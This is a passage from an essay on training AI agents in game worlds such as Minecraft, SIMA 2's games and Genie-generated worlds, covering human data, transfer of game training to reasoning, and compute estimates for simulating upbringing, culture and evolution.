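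The researchers then replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. The agent could no longer tell that both messages were about doors, but it still did quite well. The original words gave a further improvement of 32% with one method and made no significant difference with the other.

The two studies are consistent, because arbitrary numbers preserve the groups that the messages create, while mismatched captions destroy them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing up the world well, whether or not the learner understands the words. An agent in Minecraft can get a similar benefit from item counts without reading any words.

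### Learning from recordings of people

Recorded play passes on human knowledge in a different form. It shows a learner what to do without naming anything or giving reasons. There are huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but as OpenAI explains, they do not show which keys the players pressed. VPT, the system that Baker and colleagues developed there, dealt with this in five steps:

1. Contractors played Minecraft while the researchers recorded the picture, every key press and every mouse movement.
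2. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a labelling model, which works out what a player did by looking at the video before and after each moment. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of video online and kept about 70,000, discarding clips from other game modes and those with things like a player's face on the screen.
4. The labelling model filled in the missing actions. A second network then learned to predict each action from the earlier video alone.
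5. The researchers trained this second network further on videos of the early part of the game, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

Labelling is easier than playing because the labelling model's input includes the video that follows each action. If a block breaks, the player was probably attacking it. An agent has to choose an action before the result appears, and to imitate a person it also has to infer what that person was trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings, costing roughly \$2,000, might have been enough to train the labelling model.

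After the fourth step, the network could chop down trees and build crafting tables, but it built only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with the contractors' 5.44. After the fifth, it collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players collected diamonds in 15% and made the pickaxe in 12%. A skilled player usually needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to make the pickaxe.

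Baker and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning from random weights with the same rewards and controls. That agent never learned to collect logs reliably, which is good evidence that human examples can determine whether an agent learns a task at all. Even with those examples, the reinforcement learning stage still took about 1.3 million games, or more than 20 years of play.

The network could also easily lose some of the skills it had learned by imitating people. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised it for moving too far from its original imitative behaviour. Without the penalty, it got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably lost the skills for later steps before it got far enough to be rewarded for them.

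Baker and colleagues described tasks like these as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. Hafner and colleagues later trained the earlier version of Dreamer to find diamonds without human recordings, but they simplified the controls, so their result does not refute this claim.

Dreamer 4 did use the human controls. It learned from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings and practised only inside its own predictions. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of hour-long games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues compared it with a version of VPT that had only imitated people, which made sticks in 53% of games but seldom got further. Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT, which trained on about 70,000 hours of video. Hafner and colleagues reported 100 times less, but they were counting all 270,000 hours that Baker and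 colleagues found.

| Agent | Human recordings | Practice in the real game | Controls | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's comparison agent | None | Yes | Human | None; it never reliably collected logs |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with actions | Yes | Human | Almost 20% of 10-minute games |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | No | Human | 0.7% of 60-minute games |
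| Earlier Dreamer | None | Yes | Simplified | 0.4% of 30-minute games |

Only the first two rows come close to a controlled comparison, because the others differ in several ways at once. People also gave all four agents help other than recordings. Dreamer 4, for example, received a sequence of tasks to follow on the way to a diamond, much like the earlier agent's milestones.

Dreamer 4 could learn most of what it knew about Minecraft by watching video without a record of the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of its world model on all the video but only some of the actions. With 100 hours of actions, the model got 85% of the benefit of having all of them on one measure of picture accuracy, and 100% on another.

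Hafner and colleagues also tested whether general knowledge would help more. They further trained Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images, to imitate the contractors. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, more often than a network trained from scratch to imitate them. But imitation worked better still when it started from Dreamer 4's world model, even though Gemma had learned from far more data. Training on a lot of Minecraft video seems to have been better preparation for the game than training on general text and images. The test did not show how well Gemma could have played by reasoning in words, because it was used only to choose actions.

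### Whether language carries ways of thinking

janus's argument assumes that people pass on useful ways of thinking through language, as well as facts. Counting is a good test, because number words are part of a method. Someone counting sheep matches each animal to the next word in a fixed list, and the last word gives the total. That person can then remember 17 sheep as a single word.

Some languages have few or no exact number words. According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, speakers of one such Amazonian language, Pirahã, succeeded at several tasks with exact quantities but struggled with larger sets and tasks that required memory. A study of the Tsimane', another Amazonian group, found that how large a quantity people could match exactly depended on how high they could count, even though the task needed no words. Both results suggest that number words help people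 think about quantities.

Spatial strategies can sometimes replace number words. Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which have no words for high exact numbers, did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on another set of number tasks. They used spatial strategies where the Melbourne children relied on language.

Living among people who count may not be enough to teach someone to count. *The counting principle makes number words unique* discusses deaf Nicaraguans who communicate with homemade gestures and never learned to recite a list of numbers, though they handle money and live in a society that counts. The paper links the lack of a counting routine to treating larger numbers as approximate. The Mundurukú of Brazil also lack such a routine, and they use their words for one and two exactly but not their words for three and above.

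Researchers can also misjudge what a language lacks. Earlier researchers reported that counting in Awetý, a language of Brazil, stopped at five or ten. But da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues found a shared system of twenty number expressions (*Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, 2026).

The main evidence on the other side comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson point out in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that some of these people can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Brain scans also show that the areas that process language are largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning.

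*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* gives this view some further support. Researchers temporarily inhibited part of Broca's area, which helps process grammar, in healthy volunteers. The volunteers got worse at a language task but not at logical deduction. Inhibiting an area associated with logic had roughly the opposite effect, though the decline in deduction was not statistically significant.

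Other patients do less well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* reports a test in which people with aphasia had to discover the rules for sorting cards. Seventy percent of the patients found at least two of the six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension found more than one. Many who had mainly lost grammar did well. The findings support a separation between grammar and reasoning. The role of word meanings is less clear, because the same injury could have damaged both comprehension and reasoning, and some patients may not have understood the task.

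These studies of adults are weak evidence against janus's argument, because the patients had used language for decades before they lost it. They show that people who grew up with language can reason without it, but janus's argument is about where ways of reasoning come from. Someone with aphasia who can still do sums probably learned arithmetic with the help of number words, though they may no longer need them. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves regard language as a powerful means of passing on culture. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) similarly calls language a "vast reservoir of human concepts", even if people do not think in it.

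## What game worlds teach agents that already have language

A language model's training text covers things like pickaxes, so an agent built on one can skip much of the search that defeats agents trained from scratch. This knowledge might help the agent do well in a Minecraft-like world, but that world would be a good place to produce AGI only if playing in it made the agent more capable elsewhere. When an agent plays well because of what it learned from text, its success is mostly a result of the text training, not of its time in the game.

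### Winning with knowledge from text

In 2022, Fan and colleagues released MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks described in English. One of their "moonshot" goals was to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting with nothing. A year later, Voyager used a language model to write short programs that controlled a Minecraft player. It saved working programs in a library and used an automatic curriculum to pick what to try next. As Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlyphBench*, Voyager improved its play without changing the model's weights.

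This approach worked much better with some models than with others. In the crafting tests of *Orak* (2025), the three best models made six of the eight items, including a diamond pickaxe. Six open models made none, and five of them couldn't write a program that ran. All the models played the same game, so the difference came from what they had learned beforehand.

By October 2026, language models could finish Minecraft. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of a Google DeepMind model into a new random world and told them to defeat the dragon, without giving them a strategy. The agents wrote programs using Mineflayer, a standard library that reports a player's surroundings and carries out commands such as digging a block. The agents won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The run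 cost about \$520 at introductory list prices. A month earlier, a single Claude Opus 5 agent had killed the dragon using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools.

The agents used a good deal of knowledge from outside the game. For example, they had to find an underground stronghold. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest one when a player throws it. One agent threw two of them from different places, $P_1$ and $P_2$, recorded their directions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and solved

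$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

to find where the two lines crossed. The answer was 43 metres from the right room, which was over a kilometre from the agents' base. An agent could mine for years without discovering this method, but it is in any school geometry book.

The agents also learned from experience. About 21 hours in, one of them worked out that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing the dragon, and that the team could reach them by stacking dirt. But the agents kept these lessons in notes and programs, and the run did not train the model itself.

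Jeff Clune had suggested the Ender Dragon as the next big target after Dreamer's diamonds. Language models reached it first, but some of the conditions were easier. The game was on Easy difficulty, and Mineflayer planned routes and reported blocks hidden behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues also note that the model already knew a lot about Minecraft, so the run did not test whether it could play an unfamiliar game.

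### SIMA 2

Knowing about a game is much less useful when an agent has to play it through a screen, keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested two ordinary Gemini models this way in ten virtual worlds. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, completed 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger, Pro, completed 7.0%.

SIMA 2 is a version of Flash-Lite with further training in those worlds, which include the commercial games No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. It sees the game's picture and writes text that a program turns into key presses and mouse movements. The team trained it in two stages:

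1. The model learned to imitate recordings of people playing, with instructions or descriptions attached. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of them. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to stop the model from forgetting what it knew.
2. The model practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. The tests of SIMA 2 and of ordinary Gemini models may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the gap between their scores is very large. The human score understates what people can do, because some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds.

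So game worlds taught the model how to act through a human interface, which it had not learned from text and images. The interface matters even in simpler games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, the two-dimensional game with dungeons and magic, without training it to play. It earned 11.4% of the possible reward when it saw the map as a grid of symbols, 3.7% when it saw the picture, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 51.4% with the grid in a single trial. Both models had help from notes and advice for each floor, but agents trained from scratch had made little progress in a billion steps of the game.

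SIMA 2 could also use some of its skill in games it had not trained on. It succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task from MineDojo, while SIMA 1 succeeded on only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In both Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's. On samples of the tasks, people who had never played either game succeeded on about 19% of first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA Team thought SIMA 2's first attempts were getting close to this level. But people learned the rules and layout within two or three tasks, after which the team no longer counted them as beginners.

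Gemini's training data presumably included thousands of pages about Minecraft, so ASKA is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game. An early version of ASKA came out in June 2024, and its menus and buildings differ from those in the training games. But it requires skills, such as gathering wood and fighting monsters, that are common in the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

### Practice without human examples

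The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 improve in ASKA without any human recordings of the game. One Gemini model generated tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 based on the video. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts and tried again.

The first version reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. Later versions passed all of them, and their average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. The same Gemini judge gave both the training and final scores, which slightly weakens this result because SIMA 2 may have learned partly what the judge scores highly. A second test is more convincing. After practising on tasks that Gemini chose, the agent followed a person's instructions and progressed far enough in the game to build a shelter within an hour, which earlier versions could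 not do. The training loop also worked in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3, where practice in cities improved navigation in natural landscapes.

With the loop, nobody has to demonstrate each game, but it still uses human knowledge at every step. Gemini's judgements about which tasks are worth trying, and what counts as putting out a campfire, come largely from human text and pictures. The agent also needs language to read its instructions.

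SIMA 2 still has trouble with long tasks, precise control and complicated 3D scenes, and its memory is short because it has to respond quickly. In its announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind nevertheless called the agent "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence".

ByteDance has followed a similar route. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained mainly on Genshin Impact. The agent first learned to interact with objects, then basic fighting and menus, and finally the game's specific rules and how to find its way around. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on over 500 billion tokens of game recordings and other data. That agent doubled the previous best success rate in Minecraft and came close to human performance in web games it had not been trained on. However, *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which introduces a newer agent for open-world games, notes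 that agents trained on many games often lose precision and become less reliable on long tasks.

These agents have carried skills over from some games to others, which most agents trained from scratch have not done. They had also learned from far more human data, so it is hard to tell how much the games contributed.

### Whether game training helps elsewhere

SIMA 2's scores on ordinary tests are discouraging. After the imitation stage, it did 25.5% worse than the original Gemini model on competition mathematics, 16.3% worse on science questions and 4.0% worse on programming. After reinforcement learning, the drops were 15.4%, 19.5% and 8.4%. These are relative figures, so a model that had solved 60% of the mathematics problems would solve about 51% after reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team described the losses as modest, but they seem larger than that. Training in ten game worlds did not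 make the model better at mathematics as a side effect, though the team was trying only to preserve these abilities, not improve them.

The best evidence for the second claim comes from training models on much simpler games, then testing them on questions from other fields. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three text games against copies of themselves: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used Snake and a puzzle about rotating objects to train a model that takes both text and images. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used 100 small game tasks, 18 of them based on Craftax.

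In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new two-player games. A small model first learned from a larger model's play in these games and the three from SPIRAL, then played against itself.

| Experiment | Score before | Score after game training | Score after a comparison training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, three text games | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 (imitating a larger model's games) |
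| Play to Generalize, Snake only | 49.1 | 62.3 | 49.4 (Snake with random answers marked correct) |
| GlyphBench, 100 game tasks | 56.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 (mathematics problems) |
| GameSmith, 29 families of games | 45.5 | 64.9 | 60.8 (imitating the larger model on reasoning outside games) |

The scores are percentages on different sets of tests, so they can't be compared between rows. Every row shows a gain, and training on mathematics or other reasoning did no better than training on games. This is surprising for games as simple as tic-tac-toe and Snake.

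The gains behind these averages varied widely between tests, however. In the Snake experiment, the score on questions about pictures of 3D blocks rose from 54.9% to 82.6%, and the geometry score rose from 44.8% to 55.0%, but the score on the broader mathematics tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.4%. The game prompts also included mathematical advice written by GPT-4o, such as calculating distances to find the nearest apple. Without this advice, the mathematics score rose only 0.3 points, to 48.0%. Snake may have taught the model to keep track of positions, but there is little sign that it taught mathematics.

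GlyphBench's gain was on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and problems. Part of the gain seems to have come from shorter answers. The model ran out of space on 22.6% of its attempts before training and 6.5% afterwards. Training on mathematics or code also shortened answers, so this does not explain why games did slightly better. But the mathematics model had practised on the same 100 problems throughout, while the games kept producing new situations. The mathematics model also did better than the game-trained model when answers had to be short. On competition mathematics, the game-trained model scored 78.4%, compared with 78.6% before training, and it showed no clear improvement at fixing software.

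In GameSmith, imitating a larger model's game play raised the small model's score by 17.0 points, but imitating the same larger model's reasoning outside games raised it by 15.3. Most of the 17.0-point gain therefore probably came from copying a better reasoner. The small model gained another 2.4 points by playing against itself, which is a fairer estimate of what it learned from its own play.

Training on several games has worked better than training on one. Li and colleagues found that transfer grew with the number of game families. In *Stratagem* (2026), a follow-up to SPIRAL, training on several games gave the best results in six of nine tests. These findings agree with XLand and Kinetix, which suggested that agents trained from scratch generalize about as widely as their training tasks vary.

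Transfer also seems to depend on the model reasoning in words. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, and tested them in a simulated online shop. Agents that reasoned step by step succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for agents trained without such reasoning. In SPIRAL, models trained without a correction for each player's advantages gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on other tests fell from 44% to 40%. A lack of written reasoning might also help explain SIMA 2's losses, because most of its training data consisted of quick actions. Imitation may also have contributed. When Xie and colleagues trained their model to imitate Snake moves instead of rewarding it for good ones, its mathematics score fell from 47.7% to 38.0%.

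### Do games only bring out what was already there?

A sceptic would say that these models learned to reason from text, and that the games only got them to use that ability. Kuhn poker contains no algebra, so a model can hardly have learned algebra from it. The broader question of whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve is still under debate, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

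Several of SPIRAL's results support the sceptic. Training on the games raised the average score of one base model, which had not been tuned to follow instructions, by 10.5 points. But it raised the score of an instruction-tuned model by only 2.0 points, and that of a model already trained to reason by 1.4. If the games taught something new, we would expect the tuned models to gain more than this.

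The base model won 0.2% of its Pig Dice games against a fixed opponent, but 97.6% after training only on tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe has no dice, so the base model had probably been failing at something basic, such as giving its moves in the right format. A version with ordinary instruction tuning and no training on these games also won 97.6%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the games taught general methods of reasoning. For example, a poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet should fold, because folding loses one chip and calling is certain to lose two. After training, the model used this kind of calculation in 78% of its games and 28% of its mathematics solutions. It worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. This is evidence that the model used similar methods in games and mathematics, but it had surely seen these methods many times in human text.

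The strongest evidence against the sceptic comes from training on puzzles. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that training a model on puzzles, with no mathematics after its initial training, increased the share of hard mathematics problems it could solve when allowed many tries. If training only made the model pick its existing solutions more often, this share should not have risen. However, the experiment used only one model, whose initial training had included mathematics.

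Researchers could test the objection more thoroughly in several ways:

- They could give the original model hundreds of tries at each problem. If it eventually solves the problems that the game-trained model solves, the games mainly made it more reliable.
- They could give another copy of the model the same amount of training on something else, as GameSmith and GlyphBench did. This would separate the effect of games from the effect of more practice at answering questions.
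- They could train a network with random weights on the same games. It might master tic-tac-toe, but it would not be able to read a mathematics question. Comparing it with the language model on new games without words would show how much of the transfer depends on text.
- They could test models on tasks that no text describes, such as games with freshly invented rules and symbols. If the game-trained model learns the new rules faster than the original, it has probably learned something about learning itself.

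The saving $G$ proposed earlier for agents trained from scratch would suit the last of these tests, where it would compare how much practice the two models need in the invented game. For Minecraft, researchers would have to train the language model in the game and then test it in a world with different recipes and physics, because otherwise it could rely on what it had read.

For now, the sceptic seems mostly right about mathematics and reasoning. The games are too simple to contain the knowledge these tests require, and models that already reason well gain the least. But SIMA 2 is a clear exception to the general objection, because ordinary Gemini models could barely play its games. Greater reliability can also be valuable, because one wrong step can ruin a long solution.

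### What a game cannot supply

Even a player who can read and reason can learn from a game only what its designers put there. In Minecraft, a furnace that burns wooden planks can smelt iron, but a real one needs charcoal or another fuel that burns much hotter. A language model may know this from books, but it can't check by playing the game. The same applies to questions that nobody has answered yet. An agent that had read every medical paper still couldn't find out whether a new drug works by playing Minecraft, however long it played.

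Actions in a game also have different consequences from actions in the real world. During the fight with the Ender Dragon, the dragon sometimes got stuck, and the agents found that they could reset it by leaving its island empty. All four jumped to their deaths within six minutes, because dead players wake up in their beds. This is sensible in Minecraft, and human players do it too. But an agent that learned how to treat danger from 605 deaths like these would be badly prepared for work where mistakes can't be undone.

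In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode", but said that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games". A robot may have more time to think than a player hunting deer in Valheim, but it also has to deal with things that no game designer has anticipated and no language model has predicted.

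SIMA 2's self-improvement loop has the same limitation. If the Gemini judge is wrong about how something works, SIMA 2 will learn to act on that mistake. Playing ASKA can expose some of these mistakes, but only those about ASKA itself. For example, a badly built shelter will not appear on the screen.

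## What it would cost to do without human data

Barnes objected that training agents entirely in simulation wastes computing power compared with training on human data. Cannell later put a number on it while answering Millidge. He assumed that a brain-sized network needs $10^{16}$ operations a second and that growing up takes $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years:

$$10^{16} \times 10^{9} = 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

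He equated this with about 300 years of work by one graphics processor, at a cost of less than \$10 million.

If Cannell is right, raising an agent in simulation would take far less computation than training a leading language model. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, enough for 50 such upbringings. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of 2026 may have used around $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations.

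One upbringing would not be enough, because Cannell expects to try many designs before finding a good one. The network might also need more experience than a person does. If researchers need $N$ upbringings, each with $k$ times a person's experience, the total is

$$C = 10^{25} \times N \times k$$

Enough compute already exists for a large $N$. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could do over 20 GPT-4-size training runs each month. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so that site could raise more than 40 of Cannell's agents a month.

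The bigger worry is $k$, which Cannell implicitly sets to 1. AdA needed more than a century of game time to become a quick learner in a world of coloured shapes. Language models also read far more words than a child hears. VPT, which Cannell offered as an encouraging example, reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of about ten years of play, but it learned from recordings of people, so it supports Barnes.

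Nobody has tested Cannell's figure directly. The Dreamer agents that found diamonds each trained for about nine days on one graphics processor, using less than $10^{21}$ operations, or under one ten-thousandth of an upbringing. Their limited abilities are weak evidence of what an agent trained with $10^{25}$ operations could do.

### Recreating human culture

Millidge did not put a number on the cost of recreating the process that generated human data, but a crude one is easy to get. About $10^{11}$ people have ever lived, and at Cannell's rate their lives would take

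$$10^{11} \times 10^{25} = 10^{36} \text{ operations}$$

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing power equals that of 15 million H100s, Nvidia chips that can each do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Together they could do about $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations in a year at full speed, so they would need 2 million years to simulate everyone.

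Growth in computing capacity probably wouldn't be enough on its own. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the total grew at that rate for 16 years, it would be about two million times larger, and the world's chips could do the whole calculation in a year. But the chips of January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, and two million times as many would use about a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now, so chips would also have to become far more energy-efficient.

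The estimate may be far too high. Many people died in childhood, and most of the rest spent their lives doing what their parents had done. Simulated agents could also directly copy what others have learned, without each spending 20 years growing up. If simulating one life in a million were enough, the total would fall to $10^{30}$, which would take all those chips about two years.

Nicaraguan Sign Language gives a much lower figure for language alone. Suppose 400 deaf pupils spent ten years creating it. At Cannell's rate, that takes

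$$400 \times (3.15 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{16} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27} \text{ operations}$$

or about two and a half times Grok 4's training run. Inventing a language might therefore be quite affordable for a group of agents that learn like children. janus's worry about brute-force search applies to agents that don't.

The estimate of $10^{36}$ could also be far too low. It again sets $k$ to 1, and it counts only one history, which happened to produce science. People lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing, and a second run might take longer to produce science or never produce it. Above all, the estimate leaves out the evolution of the human brain.

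### Recreating evolution

Ajeya Cotra estimated that missing part in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, which tried to forecast when developers would have enough computing power for AI that transforms the world. One of her reference points was the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She took the period to be about $10^{16}$ seconds. For the average moment, she assumed $10^{21}$ animals alive, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that does $10^4$ operations a second:

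$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41} \text{ operations}$$

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives $10^{45}$, but this seems to be a mistake, since Cotra's numbers multiply to $10^{41}$. She gave this reference point only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation for the brains but not for the world that stimulated them. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to measure how much this matters but found it hard to make progress. Cotra had thought that the agents would probably need more computation than their environment, though she was less sure about complex simulated worlds.

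The cost of simulating the world is hard to settle because it depends on how much detail evolution needed. Giving the world as much computing power as the brains would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the world's share would be about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second for each square of ten metres by ten, roughly four times what a computer recommended for Minecraft can do. But this is only $10^4$ operations a second per worm, which is very little for simulating the soil, chemicals and other creatures around it.

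Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to set an upper bound on the estimate by converting the energy Earth has received from the sun into computation. They got $6 \times 10^{40}$ operations using the efficiency of a human brain and $2 \times 10^{40}$ using that of the whole body. These bounds look doubtful. Earth has received roughly $3 \times 10^{33}$ joules since the first neurons, and a 20-watt brain doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, Cotra's figure for a person, does $5 \times 10^{13}$ per joule. Multiplying the two gives about $10^{47}$ operations, so the lower bounds would hold only if a tiny share of the sunlight counted. In any case, reducing the estimate from $10^{41}$ to $2 \times 10^{40}$ would make no practical difference here.

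Engineers might do much better than natural selection, for the reasons Shulman and Bostrom gave. But Cotra counted a single run of evolution that we know succeeded, and the observer selection effect means that run may have been unusually lucky.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected new approaches to AI to make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such break had come by 2026, and that Cotra's main error was about algorithms. She assumed their efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Combined with extra hardware, this made effective computing power grow 10.7-fold a year. If that continued, developers would get from $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ to $10^{41}$ in about 13 years. This illustrates a complaint by another critic, Nostalgebraist, that Cotra's conclusions relied heavily on assuming that growth would continue.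 With enough years of exponential growth, even rerunning evolution becomes feasible. The recent efficiency gains came largely from models that learn from human data, and it's unclear how far those gains would carry over to agents that don't.

### Which costs a learner has to pay

These estimates differ by a factor of $10^{16}$ because they cover different amounts of work. The times in the table assume that all the world's AI chips in January 2026 did nothing else and ran at full speed.

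| What the simulation has to redo | Operations | Grok 4 runs | Time on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One upbringing | $10^{25}$ | 1/50 | 11 minutes |
| The invention of a language by 400 child-like learners | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 2.5 | 1 day |
| Every human life so far | $10^{36}$ | 2 billion | 2 million years |
| The evolution of nervous systems | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion | 200 billion years |

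Cannell's figure includes only the first of these, several times over. He assumes that researchers can find a learning algorithm about as good as the brain's without repeating evolution, and that people will be there to teach the agents language. Someone who grants both assumptions should find his figure reasonable. janus, who was comparing training on human data with starting from nothing, did not grant them.

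The second assumption is affordable only if the first holds. At the \$20 an hour implied by the budget for VPT's recordings, paying Cannell's thousand volunteers for a total of 80,000 hours would cost \$1.6 million. If the agents needed a thousand times as much conversation as a child, the cost would rise to \$1.6 billion, and a million people would have to take part. Researchers could replace the volunteers with a language model, but the agents would then be learning indirectly from human text.

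Barnes's objection is therefore strong against existing learning algorithms and weak against the one Cannell hopes to find.

### The cost of the world itself

Cannell also thinks that running the world takes little computation compared with running the agents. This is clearly right for Minecraft. A computer recommended for the game can do about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations a second, one twenty-thousandth of what Cannell allows for a single brain. The game also needs little computation to stay consistent, because it stores every block that a player has changed. A chest that an agent buries will still be there ten years later.

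janus had a more detailed world in mind. Nobody could build all of it in advance, so the simulator would have to invent places as agents reached them, and it might contradict what it had invented before. Cannell replied that generating detail on demand need not cause any more inconsistency than other practical approximations do. That seems right for a simulator that keeps a record of its world, but many of the most realistic generated worlds now come from neural networks that predict the next picture.

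An early example was Oasis, a copy of Minecraft in which a network generated each frame from the previous one. When a player looked straight up or down, the network lost information about the surroundings and generated a new world (Willison, 2024), which is a particularly pure case of janus's problem.

Later networks have done better. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a world people can move around in, at 24 frames a second. Its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can use what it showed up to about a minute earlier. If someone walks away from a building and returns within that time, the trees beside it should look the same. The model has no built-in three-dimensional map, so it has to use earlier frames to keep the world consistent, and small errors can accumulate.

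Its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026 with better physics, sound and characters who can talk. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But when Google released it to subscribers in November, a session lasted only about a minute, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google extended Genie 3's sessions to three minutes at the same time. Even at three minutes each, Cannell's 32-year upbringing would take over five million sessions.

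The remaining weaknesses matter a lot for a simulated childhood. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that the model has trouble with interactions among several independent agents and that objects can drift or change as a session goes on. Clear text often appears only if the user's description includes it. Genie 4 therefore falls well short of simulating a village of agents with a shared history and a library. These models may also weaken Cannell's claim about cost, because the world is now a neural network that has to run many times a second.

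### Training agents in generated worlds

DeepMind wants to use such worlds to train agents. In its announcement of Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) said that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had traditionally held back more general agents, much as Ngo had argued. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested whether SIMA and Genie 3 worked together by having a version of SIMA pursue goals in Genie 3's worlds, using only navigation commands. SIMA 2 later practised in Genie 3 too, but it had first learned from human language and recordings of human play.

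A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that agents can learn something useful in a generated world. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used seven simple video games with program-generated levels. They first trained a network to predict the next picture, using recordings of expert, mediocre and random play. Other networks predicted rewards and when a game would end. The agent then practised only in the games these networks simulated, as Dreamer 4 had practised in its own simulation.

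Half the time, the agent started from a random recorded situation and played for a random length of time. Otherwise it returned to a situation that had gone better than it expected. The researchers measured this with

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for a step and $V$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent expected 2 more points, then earned 1 and now expects another 3, $\delta_t$ is 2. Situations with large positive values probably had more to teach it, so it practised them more often.

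On real levels it had never seen, the agent did significantly better than agents trained by earlier methods. This transfer was between levels of the same game, like Dreamer's transfer between Minecraft landscapes. Güzel and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown models trained on large amounts of internet data to be useful for training generalist agents. SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3 is a first step, though improved navigation is a narrow result.

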